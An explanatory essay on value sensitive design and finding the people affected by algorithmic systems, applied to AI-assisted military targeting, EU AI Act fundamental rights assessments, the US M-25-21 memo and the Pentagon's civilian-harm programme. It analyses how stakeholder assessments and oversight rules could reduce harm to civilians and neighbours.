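Value sensitive design is a family of methods, in development since the mid-1990s, for taking human values into account while designing technology. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, whom it affects even though they rarely or never use it. Designers list both, write down the likely benefits and harms to each group, and explain why they include some groups in the design process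 and leave others out. In one project on a phone app for bus passengers, this exercise identified the bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders.

Suppose an air force uses software to choose its strikes. The objective is the total importance of the targets destroyed, and the only constraint is a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike. The software proposes bombing a house because it has flagged a man who lives there as a fighter.

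| Group | Type | Likely effect | Term that registers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst and approving officer | Direct | Distress, or blame for a mistake | None |
| The man, if he is a fighter | Indirect | Death | Objective, as a gain |
| The man, if he is a civilian | Indirect | Death | Objective, also as a gain |
| Family and neighbours who die | Indirect | Death | Constraint, if the estimate includes them |
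| Family and neighbours who survive | Indirect | Injury, grief, loss of a home | None |
| People who depend on the water main under the street | Indirect | Thirst and disease | None |
| People the fighter would have attacked | Indirect | Safety | Objective, roughly |

A man the software wrongly flags is worse off than if the specification had left him out, because his death raises the score. The limit covers only deaths, and only those that somebody has estimated. If the air force expects four deaths in the building, the strike is within the limit. But if the bomb also breaks a water main serving 3,000 people, and one in 1,000 of them dies of disease, the strike kills seven.

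The word "indirect" can mislead because it describes a person's contact with the software, not how much he stands to lose. The analyst is a direct stakeholder because he uses the software, even though the man being bombed, an indirect stakeholder, has more to lose.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that indirect stakeholders are harder to find. Designers can often name most of a system's users, but its indirect effects may be widespread and diffuse, which makes it hard to pick out the people it affects significantly. The table could also include the shopkeeper who loses his customers and the cousin who takes in the survivors.

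A value scenario can help identify the people a system affects. It is a short story about what happens when many people use a technology for a long time. For example, if residents learn that the air force flags people by their phones, many may switch their phones off, and then they can't call an ambulance. Switched-off phones would also make occupied houses look empty to an army that counts residents by phone. Someone listing the people affected by a single strike would probably miss both problems.

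Designers can also ask people to imagine a system from more than one position. In a study of software that lets parents monitor teenagers' phones, participants first imagined being a parent who used it, then imagined that a parent of their child's friend used it. A targeting officer could similarly imagine living next door to someone who shares a militant's name.

### Turning an objection into a constraint

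After listing the stakeholders, developers can use a method called value dams and flows to help decide what to change in the software. They first discard any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). The dams act as constraints, and the flows act roughly as an objective.

Suppose the city with the housing inspectors consults 200 tenants, and 12 of them (6%) strongly object to visits without notice because they have had violent partners. If the city has agreed to drop any practice that at least 5% strongly object to, it drops unannounced visits, even if the other 188 tenants don't mind them. Averaging all 200 opinions would have hidden the 12 tenants' objections.

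The method works less well for arrests and air strikes. A suspect may object to every way of arresting him, and a fighter to every way of bombing him, so the planners have to decide whose objections count. Someone also has to choose the percentage, usually the organisation that wants the system.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will require some organisations to carry out a similar exercise, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty applies before the first use of a high-risk AI system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The high-risk uses include some in policing, immigration and welfare. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

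The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must name the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how those affected can complain.

This wording isn't restricted to the people whom a system scores, so an assessment could cover a suspect's children or the couple downstairs. But Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to talk to any of them. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, only suggests that the organisation could involve representatives of affected groups. Article 27 requires the organisation to send its results to a supervisory authority, but not to wait for approval. The housing department could write that families may lose their homes, describe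 its complaints desk, and keep maximising the number of violations found.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, reduces duplicated work by letting organisations copy or refto relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. However, a data protection assessment starts with the people whose data an organisation processes. The couple downstairs may have no data in the system, so somebody has to remember to add them.

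The Omnibus also postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, which include law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The European Union says it did this because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. Systems already in use on the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore have 33 months before it needs an assessment.

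So there is no record yet of what these assessments achieve. They may be most useful as evidence. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the supervisory authority when their work requires it. Such a body could act for a family that has never heard of the software. The public will see much less, because police and immigration systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU's database.

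Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore would not require a European army to assess how a tool like Lavender affects people's rights. It would apply if a police force used the same tool.

### The US rule on high-impact AI

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also give people a way to appeal and, where appropriate, seek feedback from users and the public. Each agency had until April 2026 to apply these practices to the systems it already used, or stop using those systems, unless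 its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The weakness is that an agency decides whether its software is a principal basis for decisions before it has to look for the people those decisions affect. If it decides the software is not, as the Department of Homeland Security did for its arrest map ELITE, it never has to look for them.

A better test would be to ask what would happen if the output were different. If changing a score on the map would send the arrest team to another district, the software affects residents of both districts, whatever the legal basis for each arrest. An agency could run this test on last month's operations in an afternoon.

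Appeals similarly help only people who receive a decision and know about it. A neighbour whom officers questioned on the pavement has no decision to appeal. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so the armed forces follow their own rules.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The American military has its own plan for mitigating and responding to civilian harm. *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Finkelstein and Kittrie, 2025) traces it to 2017, when Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, ordered a review of civilian casualties in the campaign against the Islamic State group. The review found that American operations had harmed more civilians than the United States had recognised, and that commanders lacked the staff and procedures to do better.

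In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued an action plan that created new posts in the operational commands. Congress also established a research and support centre. The plan included "civilian environment teams" to help commanders understand how people live around an operation and what infrastructure they rely on. Such a team could have told the air force in the example about the water main.

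Unlike an assessment on paper, this approach relies on staff who work on actual operations, so they can notice that a clinic opened last month. They also work for the commander, who can change the weapon or the time of the attack while the plan is still a draft. But they are advisers, and the same chain of command that wants the strike decides how many of them there are.

By March 2025, the press was reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the programme and the centre as part of wider budget cuts. A secretary can't repeal the statute behind the centre, but he can leave very few people to do the work. By the time of the Minab strike a year later, only one person was left on Central Command's team.

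Finkelstein and Kittrie wanted to save the programme by shifting its emphasis to "precision lethality", meaning attacks that are accurate as well as deadly. They accepted that its guidance could constrain troops too much if people misunderstood it or applied it badly. But they argued that much civilian harm comes from hitting the wrong target, which also wastes munitions, lets the real enemies escape and helps them recruit.

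This was a sensible way to persuade Hegseth, but it also changes what the staff are for. Better information serves both the air force and civilians when it prevents a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse. Their interests diverge when the air force has found the right man at home with his children. The bomb isn't wasted and the enemy doesn't escape, so the children's deaths count mainly through their effect on support for the war. Staff who have to justify their programme by lethality will find accurate strikes like this the hardest to object to.

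### Checking a target before anyone sees a name

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Most discussion of how to do this with AI concerns whether the operator at the end of the process has enough time or trusts the machine too much. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) argues that an army can, and sometimes must, take precautions at earlier stages, where no operator is involved.

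He uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate. His stages fit what +972's sources described:

| Stage | What an army could check | Reported problem in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Whether it may lawfully attack everyone in the class | Developers used "operative" loosely |
| Choice of method | Whether software, an analyst or a soldier on the spot would make fewer mistakes | No known test on the same cases |
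| Choice of features | Whether the signs still separate fighters from civilians | Fleeing families also change homes and phones |
| Classification | Whether this person belongs to the class | A check of about 20 seconds |
| Identification and location | Whether this is the same person, and where he is | Targets had given their phones to other people |

Wolf argues that precautions are needed at each of these stages, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people on a list are not fighters, and that 45 of the 900 real fighters have passed their phones to someone else. An army that follows all 1,000 phones will go after the wrong person 145 times. Checking perfectly whether each person is a fighter, but not who has the phone, would still leave 45 mistakes, while checking only that each phone is still with its owner would leave 100.

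Early checks also take little time, which matters because the law requires only what is feasible. Suppose ten analysts spend 100 hours each examining the definition of a fighter and the features that the model uses. For a list of 37,000 names, that is about a minute and a half per name. An army in a hurry may plausibly say that it can't spend a day investigating every man, but it would struggle to say that it has no time for these early checks.

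These checks protect people whom an army might mistake for a target, but not the family of a man who really is one. Other precautions and the rule of proportionality are supposed to protect the family, but a team that has carefully verified its target may still know very little about who else is in the house.

### Proxy design as a conflict of interest

In all these procedures, the organisation that wants the system also looks for the people the system might harm. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain why it may not look thoroughly. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things the other can't easily find out.

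In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an organisation is the principal and the software is its agent. Cofone and Strandburg instead treat the organisation as the agent and the public as the principal. This also applies to private companies when the law makes them responsible for public aims, as laws against discrimination do. The organisation picks the proxy, while the public sees only the resulting decisions and can't tell whether a better proxy was available at a reasonable price.

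Even without malice, an organisation may choose a cheap proxy because the proxy's errors harm other people. It may also put too much effort into preventing the errors that people will blame it for, such as wrongful releases in bail cases. When a decision is automated, the same incentives affect whoever designs or buys the system. When Amazon tried to automate screening job applicants, it trained the software on its past hiring, and the software learned the old preference for men.

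Organisations often justify secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg think that courts and regulators should not accept these claims without scrutiny, because secrecy also hides poor design. They propose that strong differences in errors between social groups, or a strong imbalance between types of error, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut.

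Suppose a detention system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases. It holds 190 people who would have harmed nobody and releases 10 who are dangerous. The agency would have to explain the imbalance. It might answer that a wrongful release does far more damage, which may be right, but people could then argue about whether one wrongful release is as bad as 19 wrongful detentions. Publishing the two totals would not help anybody cheat. If publishing more details would, the agency could show them to an oversight body instead.

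The proposal gives outsiders a reason to intervene that doesn't depend on the agency's goodwill. But it is hard to apply to cases such as bail, because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. Error rates also cover only the people the system makes decisions about. To account for neighbours, a regulator would need additional figures, such as how many other residents officers disturbed for each correct arrest.

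A harder problem is deciding who belongs to the public. Civilians in a foreign city have no vote and no regulator in the country that bombs them. Even at home, most voters may want more detention and care little about the people detained by mistake. An agency that faithfully served such a public would solve the principal-agent problem without making either group safer.

### Whether an assessment changes the specification

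Finding the people a system affects helps them only if something changes as a result. Friedman and colleagues give two encouraging examples. Staff at a large software company were concerned about their privacy and reputations when the company was building a shared store of code and advice. The designers combined features such as anonymous posting with management rules on how contributions would count in annual reviews. In another project, they added terms to a software licence to protect the privacy of people whose phones reported their location.

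These are real changes, and some were to the rules around the software, which a purely technical review might have left alone. But the people affected were mostly employees and users, whom a company has reasons to keep happy. The method's developers also chose the examples, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

There is less evidence on systems that can lock people up or kill them. In Amsterdam, officials removed age and other variables after the Participation Council objected, but kept the target variable and went ahead with the pilot. Until the cuts, the Pentagon's programme changed who took part in planning, which is different from changing how much harm a plan is allowed to cause.

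An organisation could make an assessment's effect on a system easy to check by saving the specification beforehand and comparing it with the version it finally uses. If the target variable, objective, constraints and threshold are all the same, the assessment did not change the optimisation, though it may have improved a leaflet or training course.

### Consultation after the decision

A common criticism of consultation is that it legitimises what an organisation has already decided. Officials present a nearly finished system, listen politely and record that they have consulted the community. If the system later does harm, they can point to the meetings, and the people who attended may even share some of the blame.

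Friedman and colleagues' motto, "progress, not perfection", suggests a reply. Without consultation, the same developers would choose the same target variable but know less about its effects. Even if officials ignore an objection, it leaves a dated record that journalists, courts and elected representatives can use later. Participants can also refuse to lend their names to a project, as the Participation Council did when it withdrew.

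The reply is convincing only if people can publish their objections and the organisation has to answer them in writing. Timing matters even more, because once a city has paid for a model that predicts "investigation worthy" applications, a suggestion that it look for unclaimed benefits instead will sound like a request to start again. Anyone can test a consultation by comparing the date the organisation chose its target variable with the date it first asked the people affected.

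### People in an enemy's territory

An air force can't ask a family what they think about bombing the house next door, because asking would warn the target and an armed group might punish the family for answering. The planners would also have reason to doubt the answer.

But much of what planners need to know doesn't depend on the address. Before a campaign, they could ask refugees, former residents, doctors, water engineers and aid workers how people in the area live, including whether relatives share phones and where families go when they flee. Almost any former resident of Gaza could probably have warned the army that brothers pass phones to one another and that displaced people crowd into their relatives' homes.

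Such advisers have their own biases. Refugees may hate the government they fled or remember a city that has since changed, and some people will lie to protect a fighter. Planners should therefore check the answers much as they would any other intelligence.

Finkelstein and Kittrie also raise the problem of human shields. If the presence of civilians reliably stops an attack, an unscrupulous enemy has a reason to keep civilians near his weapons. This is a reason not to publish an exact casualty limit. Finkelstein and Kittrie want the Pentagon's programme to record how far the enemy is responsible for civilian deaths, which could help assign blame fairly. But a child whom fighters keep in a building is in as much danger as one who happens to live there, so the estimate has to include her. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians.

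After a strike, the planners no longer need to keep the address secret, so an army could ask survivors such as the Malaka brothers, by phone or through an aid organisation, how many people had been in the house. It could use their answers to correct its estimate for the next crowded house.
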